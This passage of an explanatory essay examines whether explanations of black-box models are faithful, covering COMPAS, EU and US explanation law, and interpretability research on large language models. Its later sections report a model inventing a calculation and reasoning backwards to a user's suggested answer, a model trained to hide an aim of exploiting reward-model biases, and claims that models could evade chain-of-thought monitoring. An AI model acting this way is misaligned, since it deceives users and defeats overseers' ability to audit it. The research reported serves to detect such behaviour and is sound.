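Rudin also objects that a black box with an explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot. If a saliency map for an x-ray classifier highlights a hospital tag, either the classifier relies on the tag or the map is wrong, and the engineers must find out which before repairing anything. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps marked such tags strongly even for networks that hardly used them, so engineers can waste a lot of time on false leads. With a rule list, they can look for a condition about the tag.

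However, the map can point engineers to the tag, which they might never have thought of otherwise, and they can check whether the classifier relies on it by removing it and running the classifier again. Rudin similarly concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem with the x-ray network that picked up on the word "portable".

### A form with 130 entries

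Typing mistakes are another kind of hidden error. The estimate that 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one assumes that each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). Rudin says only that more than half of forms would contain an error, which holds for any error rate above about 0.53% per entry. She adds that two people in identical circumstances could get different bail decisions because of a typo, which some consider procedurally unfair.

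The 73% figure depends on the errors being independent. Suppose clerks get 10% of the entries wrong on a tenth of the forms and make no mistakes on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of forms contain an error.

Even with a readable model, somebody has to notice such errors. If a clerk records a 30-year-old's one prior offence as five, the CORELS rules predict arrest, as they should for someone with five priors. Readability helps because the reason for the prediction, "more than three prior offences", is short enough to read out in court, and the defendant knows it is false. If the clerk had recorded five priors as one, the rules would predict no arrest, and the defendant would have no motive to object.

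Much of the advantage also comes from using three inputs instead of 130, and a black box with three inputs would share it. Courts can reduce typing errors for any model by having two clerks enter each form separately and checking every difference. A mistake then goes undetected only if both clerks make it. If each clerk mistypes 1% of entries, that happens in at most one entry in 10,000, so at most about 1.3% of the 130-entry forms would contain an error.

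### Two proposals

Rudin discusses two rules that governments could adopt. The stronger rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model exists that performs equally well. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods.

In her article's title, she tells people to use interpretable models instead of black boxes, but neither proposal reserves high-stakes decisions for interpretable models. The stronger rule still allows a black box that is slightly more accurate than any interpretable model. The weaker one allows any black box, as long as buyers can see what they would gain or lose by choosing a simpler model.

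Rudin expects the stronger rule to stop companies from selling recidivism models and possibly credit scores. To replace the lost licence fees, she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She warns that if governments applied the rule too broadly, companies might stop working on problems where machine learning could benefit society.

Another of her reasons for putting pressure on the sellers is that they don't necessarily suffer the consequences of a bad prediction. A prisoner may serve years too long because of a mistake in a complicated score, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. She compares these companies with the credit rating agencies whose mortgage ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

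### Who has to prove what

Rudin wants the burden of proof to fall on the organisation that produces the black box. Taken literally, this would require the organisation to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, which is usually impossible. Even the proof CORELS gives covers only rule lists, not scoring systems, additive models or models that use features nobody has thought of.

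If outsiders have to produce the rival model instead, they need the data. Angelino and colleagues could match COMPAS with a few rules because ProPublica had obtained Broward County's records. A company that released nothing could not be challenged this way.

A regulator could settle for evidence of a serious search for an interpretable model, and give the data to an independent body so that other teams could try to beat the result. The weaker proposal needs a similar check, because a company that wants to sell its black box has a reason to fit the interpretable model carelessly. Rudin thinks the risk of criticism would discourage this, but critics would need to be able to repeat a comparison to show that it was careless.

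### What "equally accurate" requires

Accuracy figures come from samples, so two models can look equal by chance. Suppose a black box diagnoses 91% of patients correctly and an interpretable model 90%. Only the black box is right for 4% of patients, and only the interpretable model is right for 3%. In a test on 1,000 patients, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish a one-point lead from no lead. It would need about 2,800 patients for the lead to be twice its standard error.

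The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. A small test keeps the black box off the market if the company has to show that it is better, but leaves it on the market if a challenger has to show that it is no better. No test can prove that two models are exactly equal, so the regulator would also have to choose how small a difference to ignore. Showing that two equally accurate models differ by less than half a point would take roughly 11,000 patients if they disagreed as often as these two.

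Two equally accurate models can also make different mistakes. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, one model might miss 80 of the ill and raise 20 false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises 80. Both are right about 900 patients, but a hospital screening for cancer would want the second. A regulator therefore has to specify which errors matter and check them separately for groups in which a model might do worse.

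Publishing a model can change its accuracy too. Companies argue that people would game a model they could read. Rudin replies that if a rating measures the right thing, people who try to improve their rating will improve what it measures, so that a better credit score means a more creditworthy borrower. That is plausible for missed payments but less so for a penalty interest rate, which a borrower can get waived without becoming more reliable. A readable model that used the penalty rate could be as accurate as a secret black box on old records but less accurate once applicants had read it.

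### Testing instead of reading

In medicine, some critics of explanations want black boxes tested more rather than replaced with simpler models. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that medical theories about causes are often incomplete. He therefore puts carefully validated accuracy before explanation. Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism supports a similar position.

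London's argument conflicts only partly with Rudin's proposals. His argument gives no reason to choose a black box over an equally accurate readable model, and her stronger rule, like his argument, would allow a black box that is more accurate. They differ mainly over how far to trust the accuracy figures. Rudin points out that anyone who trusts a medical black box must also trust that the database behind it covers the kinds of cases the model will be used on.

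Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise explanations of single predictions in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map may show that a network used part of the lung, but not whether it used signs of pneumonia there. Doctors tend to assume that it used the features they would have looked for, so the map can reassure them when it shouldn't.

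Such a map may be worthless for an individual patient. Suppose, for illustration, that a network is right about 90 of 100 patients, and that the map highlights the relevant part of the lung for 72 of those 90 and for 8 of the 10 patients the network gets wrong. The map then looks sensible for 80 patients, and the network is right about 72 of them, or 90%, the same rate as for all 100. Seeing a sensible map therefore doesn't help a doctor judge whether to believe the prediction, even if the map is perfectly faithful to the network.

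Ghassemi and colleagues agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for trusting a decision about one patient, but they recommend thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals, instead of interpretable models. Their recommendation is hard to dispute for images, because the available interpretable models, such as prototype networks, are not very readable.

The case for interpretable models is stronger when the inputs are a short table of facts about the patient. Medicine already uses them widely in the form of scoring systems, hundreds of which physicians have developed by hand, according to Rudin. A doctor can see which facts a scoring system uses and whether one of them has lost its meaning at her hospital. Testing the system at other hospitals might not reveal this problem.

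An interpretable scoring system needs testing as much as a black box does. Rudin traces these systems back to the Burgess model of 1928, which was meant to predict whether a criminal would violate bail or parole. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the model could see this prejudice, but people still had to be willing to object to it.

### European data-protection law

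The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When companies do make such decisions, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A judgment of 27 February 2025 partly resolved Rudin's doubt about whether such an explanation has to be faithful.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

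This is a demand for a faithful explanation. An explanation that cited a penalty interest rate the model ignores would not meet it, however well it matched the model's outputs. But the customer doesn't need a complete account of the computation. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, and a tested counterfactual does this.

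The Court doesn't require an interpretable model, and publishing one might not be enough. It doesn't consider merely communicating an algorithm to be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A bank whose model consists of hundreds of readable clauses would therefore still have to identify what mattered for this customer. A company can keep using a neural network only if it can find out and truthfully explain how the network used the customer's data.

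Companies also can't refuse simply by citing trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An expert working for the court could then check the explanation against the model, which the customer usually can't do.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

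Annex III includes systems used in law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

Article 86 requires an explanation but doesn't mention its accuracy. A bank could truthfully say that a low score led an officer to refuse the loan, without saying what produced the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, an explanation that named the wrong features would fail. Article 86 doesn't require an interpretable model, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't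 already provide the right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, the similar right in the GDPR is likely to limit its practical effect.

The start date of the Article 86 right is not entirely clear. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right has formally existed since 2 August 2026.

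But a bank could argue that it doesn't have to give explanations yet, because the right depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless a system's design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exemption covers every such system now in use, so a bank that kept its present model might avoid Article 86 even after 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

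### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, American lenders must give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to black-box models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders owe precise reasons even if their model is so complex that they can't accurately identify those reasons themselves. Such a lender would have to find a better way to explain the model or stop using it to refuse people.

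The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the sample forms lenders use to give reasons and dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the bureau's reasoning for the withdrawals overall, which was that guidance that goes beyond the law is unlawful and that lawful guidance should be reissued only if that is necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and the bureau did not find that lenders using black-box models may skip the reasons.

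The duty requires a lender to give true reasons, because a feature that played no part in a refusal can't be a principal reason for it. It doesn't require an interpretable model or a full account of the computation. But a lender with a black box can have trouble identifying the reasons. For example, the loan model that denies if (A and B) or C would refuse an applicant with all three problems. It would still refuse her if any one problem were removed, so a bank that tests one problem at a time finds no reason for the refusal. The bank has to test combinations of problems. If the rule were written down, a clerk could see both reasons immediately.

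## How faithful are explanations of large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Outsiders had to guess the formula behind COMPAS, but a language model's developers know every weight in the network. For any prompt, they can also record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and run it again with those numbers changed. The model is still a black box to them because it is so large and hardly any of its numbers means anything by itself. Rudin's remedy for credit files isn't available here, because no short list of rules can translate a letter or write a program.

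Someone could correctly read a model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes, and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example of a classifier that rated a film review as negative. Its attention weights seemed to show that the word "waste" was decisive, but very different weights, concentrated on other words, give almost the same rating.

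Fu and colleagues apply Rudin's argument to large models and count research into their internal mechanisms among the post-hoc methods. This research does explain models after they are trained, but Rudin mainly had surrogate models in mind. Researchers who study a network's internals try to identify the steps in its computation, and they can test their accounts by intervening on those steps. Their explanations are post-hoc but aim to be faithful to the computation, so they have to be judged by how faithful they are.

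### Activations as a sum of features

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, a network with only two numbers to represent three concepts could use the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is nonzero for all three concepts, so no single label fits it, but the pair identifies the concept if only one is present at a time.

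A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover such concepts. It rewrites a list of activations x as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + ε

Each d is a fixed list of numbers for one learned feature. These features are patterns inside the network, not inputs such as income. Each a is the strength of that feature for the current token, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the sum leaves out. There can be millions of features, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at once. In the example with three concepts, the autoencoder might rewrite the activations (0.9, 0.1) as 0.9 times the first concept plus an error of (0, 0.1). People then label each feature by reading texts in which it is strongly active.

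The equation is always true because ε is defined as the remainder. It is informative only if ε is small, and even a small ε might contain something the network's answer depends on.

The labels can be wrong too. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) describe a feature that is active when a model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From the example texts, they first thought it represented sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every addition problem with two-digit numbers. Nobody can test every relevant input for a feature about, for example, refusing harmful requests.

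Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active for all twelve, so there was no general feature for saying "during", and several features each covered some of the contexts. In another known fault, a feature for American cities leaves out New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent them.

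### A replacement that agrees half the time

A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how one state leads to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a transcoder, which predicts what a component will output from what goes into it. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The transcoder stands in for the MLPs. It consists of features that each read the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The training minimises

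Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for active features,

where y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction, and the sum runs over all layers. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

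Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can produce text by itself. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. A model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, so 50% is far above chance. But it is lower than the 90% agreement between a black box and the surrogate that Rudin considers untrustworthy.

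Small errors add up because each layer receives input that earlier layers have already distorted. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image model. The model's performance stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only the last layers, but fell when they replaced all of them.

### What the error terms show

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. They run the original on the prompt, calculate how far the transcoder's reconstruction is off at each layer and token, and add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

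An error term makes the total match the MLP's output however poor the explanation is, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is good. Suppose that, for one prompt, one number in the output is 10 and the features' contributions add up to 8.5. An error term of 1.5 makes the total right, but so would an error term of 10 if the features contributed nothing. The error term also works only for that prompt. If the real number is 6 for another prompt and the contributions add up to 7, the old error term would raise the total to 8.5.

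The error terms are useful because they appear in the explanation. The researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influence each other and the output, and include the error terms as points with no known cause. For one prompt, they traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt and the other 39% to error terms. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out what led to the refusal.

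Showing error terms in the graph partly addresses Rudin's complaint that people can't tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong. The rule "Deny if C" looks equally definite for every applicant, including the one it gets wrong, whereas readers can see when a graph is full of error terms and know not to rely on it.

The error terms don't capture every gap, however. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it doesn't explain them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model output the word because it had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered B because B was marked internally as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

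The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive.

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a subjective judgement on prompts they had chosen. They add that the published examples are successes, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

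### Changing the steps

A graph describes the corrected replacement rather than the original model, so the researchers test the graph on the original. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorised the pair.

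If the model uses Texas as a step, changing that step should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as expected from the graph.

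A result like this is true of the original model, just like a counterfactual that a bank has tested. It holds regardless of how often the replacement agrees with the original on other prompts. But it supports only the claim that these features influence the answer through the state. The graph may still omit other influences on the answer.

An explanation's more detailed predictions sometimes fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, as if adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

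The tests are also fairly lenient. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, try several layers, and report the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, they suppressed one feature at a time and compared its effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the two responded in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only at a coarse level.

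### Brackets and unfamiliar data

Interventions on one prompt can't show whether an explanation will hold for new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small language models that they could simplify in a controlled way. They trained two-layer models on strings of brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict the closing bracket that matches an opening bracket at least ten places earlier.

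To do this, the model has to find the correct earlier bracket, which it does by comparing lists of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues compressed each list to as few as four numbers, keeping the directions that varied most in the training data. On new strings whose structure had occurred in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On strings with unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always correct, but the simplified model often made a different prediction.

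They found that simplified versions of the model kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even nesting level, which was enough to handle familiar strings. To handle unfamiliar strings, the original model also needed finer distinctions that varied less in the training data.

Another simplification, which didn't use the training data, made the model attend only to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original well up to the nesting depth seen in training, but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. An engineer would have overestimated the original model by studying this version and underestimated it by studying the compressed one.

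Rudin's argument implies that some disagreement of this kind will occur, but not where. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that the disagreements tend to occur on unfamiliar inputs, because researchers choose simplifications that work on familiar ones. The surrogate that attributed refusals to a penalty interest rate matched the model perfectly on the bank's files for the same reason. This is a serious problem for language models, since people mostly want explanations so they can predict what a model will do in untested situations.

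Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java programs, then compared them with simplified versions. The original and simplified models agreed less often on other programming languages than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java programs did not reduce agreement. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying just one part of an attention layer reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. The models were tiny by current standards, and each test in the programming experiment simplified only one part. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole mechanism would widen the gaps.

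Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could fail in this way. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function from the original and fail on unusual inputs. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer instead of only the final output. The method failed on the scrambled request for malware, which was unusual text, but the error terms made the failure obvious.

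### Better scores on smaller models

Anthropic has released circuit-tracing tools to outside researchers, while conceding that understanding of AI's inner workings lags far behind progress in its capabilities. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers a free program for training the transcoders. In two small models, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, researchers could trace about 80% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. Training a transcoder for the Llama model took 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. Larger models need far more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 processor-hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 for a 9-billion-parameter model, with the larger model's transcoder also using more features and more training text.

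Agreement with the original model can be much higher than 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 600-million-parameter model produced the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. But the two figures aren't comparable, because that test used only 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and removed the easy tokens.

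The paper also concludes too much from its agreement figure. Its researchers didn't find a certain mechanism in the smallest model, and they say the high agreement rules out a poor replacement as the reason. High output agreement makes a poor replacement less likely, but a replacement can choose the right tokens through different internal steps. To rule this out, they would need to test the original model's internal steps.

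### The model's own account

Language models can also generate explanations of their own answers. After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the result. Its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph shows only the estimate near 92 and the last digit, not this procedure. The model had learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, separately from learning to add.

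This is an extreme case of an explanation that agrees with a model's outputs without being faithful to its computation. Carrying the 1 gives the right answer to every addition problem, so a surrogate that used this method would match the model wherever the model adds correctly. Readers would also expect this explanation, but it is wrong about how the model works.

Reasoning that a model writes *before* its answer is different, because the model reads its own text as it continues, and the text can affect the answer. Reasoning of this kind, known as chain of thought, can be part of the computation instead of a report on it. But the written steps may still not be the ones that decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

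- Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the graph shows that it did.
- Asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, and the graph shows no sign of any calculation, though one may have escaped the method.
- Given the same problem and a user's suggestion that the answer was 4, it worked backwards. Its next step was to multiply by 5, so it wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The text reads like an ordinary calculation from start to finish.

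Anyone who can run the model can test for the last case without looking inside it. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested. This kind of test shows that the suggestion affected the result, but not how it did so.

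Three cases are too few to show how often written reasoning is unfaithful, and Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts where they already had a good idea of what they would find. To measure the rate, researchers have to add hints to many questions, select the answers that a hint changed, and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning omits the hint, a user who reads it to find out why the model gave its answer misses the main cause, even though the omission is not a false statement.

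Companies nevertheless use written reasoning to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra says that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. New designs could also reduce how much reasoning models write down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, and that several safety experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps are completely opaque to people. These experts don't necessarily think that Astra's own reasoning is harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, has called for an industry standard to keep written reasoning open to monitoring.

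### When one finding is enough

Someone looking for a fault doesn't need a complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and not to mention this aim. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of their biases favoured poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey's team found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would begin an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

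That finding would justify withholding the model from users, even if the researchers understood little else about it. It was easier to get than it would be in practice, because they knew the model had a hidden aim and what it was.

Repairing the model takes more knowledge. The same training had taught it to recommend chocolate in recipes, and when a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model biases influenced this answer only weakly. Most of the effect came from cooking features that had become directly connected to chocolate. Removing the features for reward-model biases could therefore leave much of this behavior intact.

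Explaining one answer to the person it affects takes more than finding a single influence on it, but less than a full account of the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Their graph of the model's computation contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which points to a gallbladder or bile-duct problem. A doctor could use that finding to check whether the model had considered the right disease. Before treating it as the reason for the answer, she would need to know the other main influences on that answer, but not how the model performs unrelated tasks.

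By contrast, an assurance that a model has no hidden aim, or will never help anyone build a weapon, covers everything the model might do. A single exception makes the assurance false, and that exception could lie in an error term, an unexplained attention pattern or a prompt nobody has tried. If an auditor examined 1,000 prompts, found nothing wrong, and got a satisfying graph for a quarter of them, she would have a partial account of the model's behaviour on 250 prompts.

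## Can a large language model be interpretable by design?

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models instead of black boxes helps only if an interpretable model can perform the task. Her claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes is mainly about structured data, but her argument that explanations of black boxes must be wrong applies to any kind of data. If no language model could be interpretable, people would have to choose between using a black box with explanations she distrusts and not using a language model at all. Several groups have therefore tried to build language models that are at least partly interpretable.

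### A transformer made mostly of zeros

In the transformers behind most language models, a neuron may take thousands of numbers as input, which makes its role hard to work out. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

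The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and connections that still gives good answers when they freeze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

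The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number, which determines whether the model closes the string with a single or double mark.

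Disabling the circuits made the model much worse at the tasks, so the model depends on them. Understanding one circuit also made it possible to predict mistakes nobody had seen. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model wrongly closes it with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Friedman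 and colleagues' simplified models went wrong on such inputs.

The circuits are still post-hoc explanations, because a separate procedure extracts them after training, and each covers only one task. The quotation-mark task uses nine of the 41 connections between its circuit's main components and the rest of the network. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This is what Lipton calls decomposability, but it doesn't make the whole model easy to follow, since reading ten million weights at one per second would take almost four months.

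Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between the two. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Used this way, the sparse model is another replacement model, and researchers have to test how well it matches the original.

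### A readable classifier on an unreadable network

Another option, which requires much less computation, is to keep the network and make only the final decision readable. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) uses a trained network to convert each text into a list of numbers, then gives the lists to a simple classifier. One of the paper's classifiers finds the training texts with the most similar lists and takes a majority vote of their labels.

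In tests on detecting toxic comments and judging whether one sentence follows from another, wrapper boxes were mostly about as accurate as the original networks. Only 12% to 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in some of those the wrapper box did better.

The explanation for a decision is the set of training texts whose labels were counted, and it is completely faithful to the classifier if the user sees all of them. People can also use it to contest the decision. If three of a comment's five neighbours are labelled "toxic" and one of those labels is wrong, correcting it reverses the decision.

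But Su and colleagues point out that these explanations don't describe the original network, which may give a different answer. The explanations also don't show why the network gave two texts similar numbers. If it gives similar numbers to all comments that mention a particular religion, a harmless comment about that religion might have five hateful comments as its nearest neighbours. A moderator could see which comments decided the vote, but not that they counted as similar because they mention the same religion. The measure of similarity is still opaque, as it is in ProtoPNet.

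According to Su and colleagues, Rudin and her co-authors list modern methods of reasoning from past cases among the grand challenges of interpretable machine learning, so their research programme extends beyond short rules for tables. A wrapper box is one such method, but it only chooses between labels and doesn't write text.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) train a network to score named concepts before it classifies a text. They used ChatGPT to generate concepts that fit each class, which gave 208 for a set of film reviews. A second program scored how closely each training text matched each concept, and the network learned to reproduce those scores. A linear layer then predicts the class from the network's scores.

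The results depend heavily on a step that corrects the training scores. If ChatGPT proposed a concept for positive reviews, the correction sets that concept's score to zero for every negative review.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Concept model | Concept model without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| News topics | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
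| DBpedia categories | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

With the correction, the concept model is about as accurate as the ordinary one. But the correction also trains the network to treat "good acting" as absent from a negative review that praises the acting. The acting score therefore partly reflects the review's overall verdict, which is a form of leakage.

Sun and colleagues evaluated faithfulness by asking people whether the texts that most activated a neuron fitted its concept, and which of two models gave better explanations. Their model's average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier work. The first question tests whether the concept names fit the neurons, but the second mostly measures plausibility, because the raters couldn't see how either model had reached its answer. Sun and colleagues also built a version of their model that generates text.

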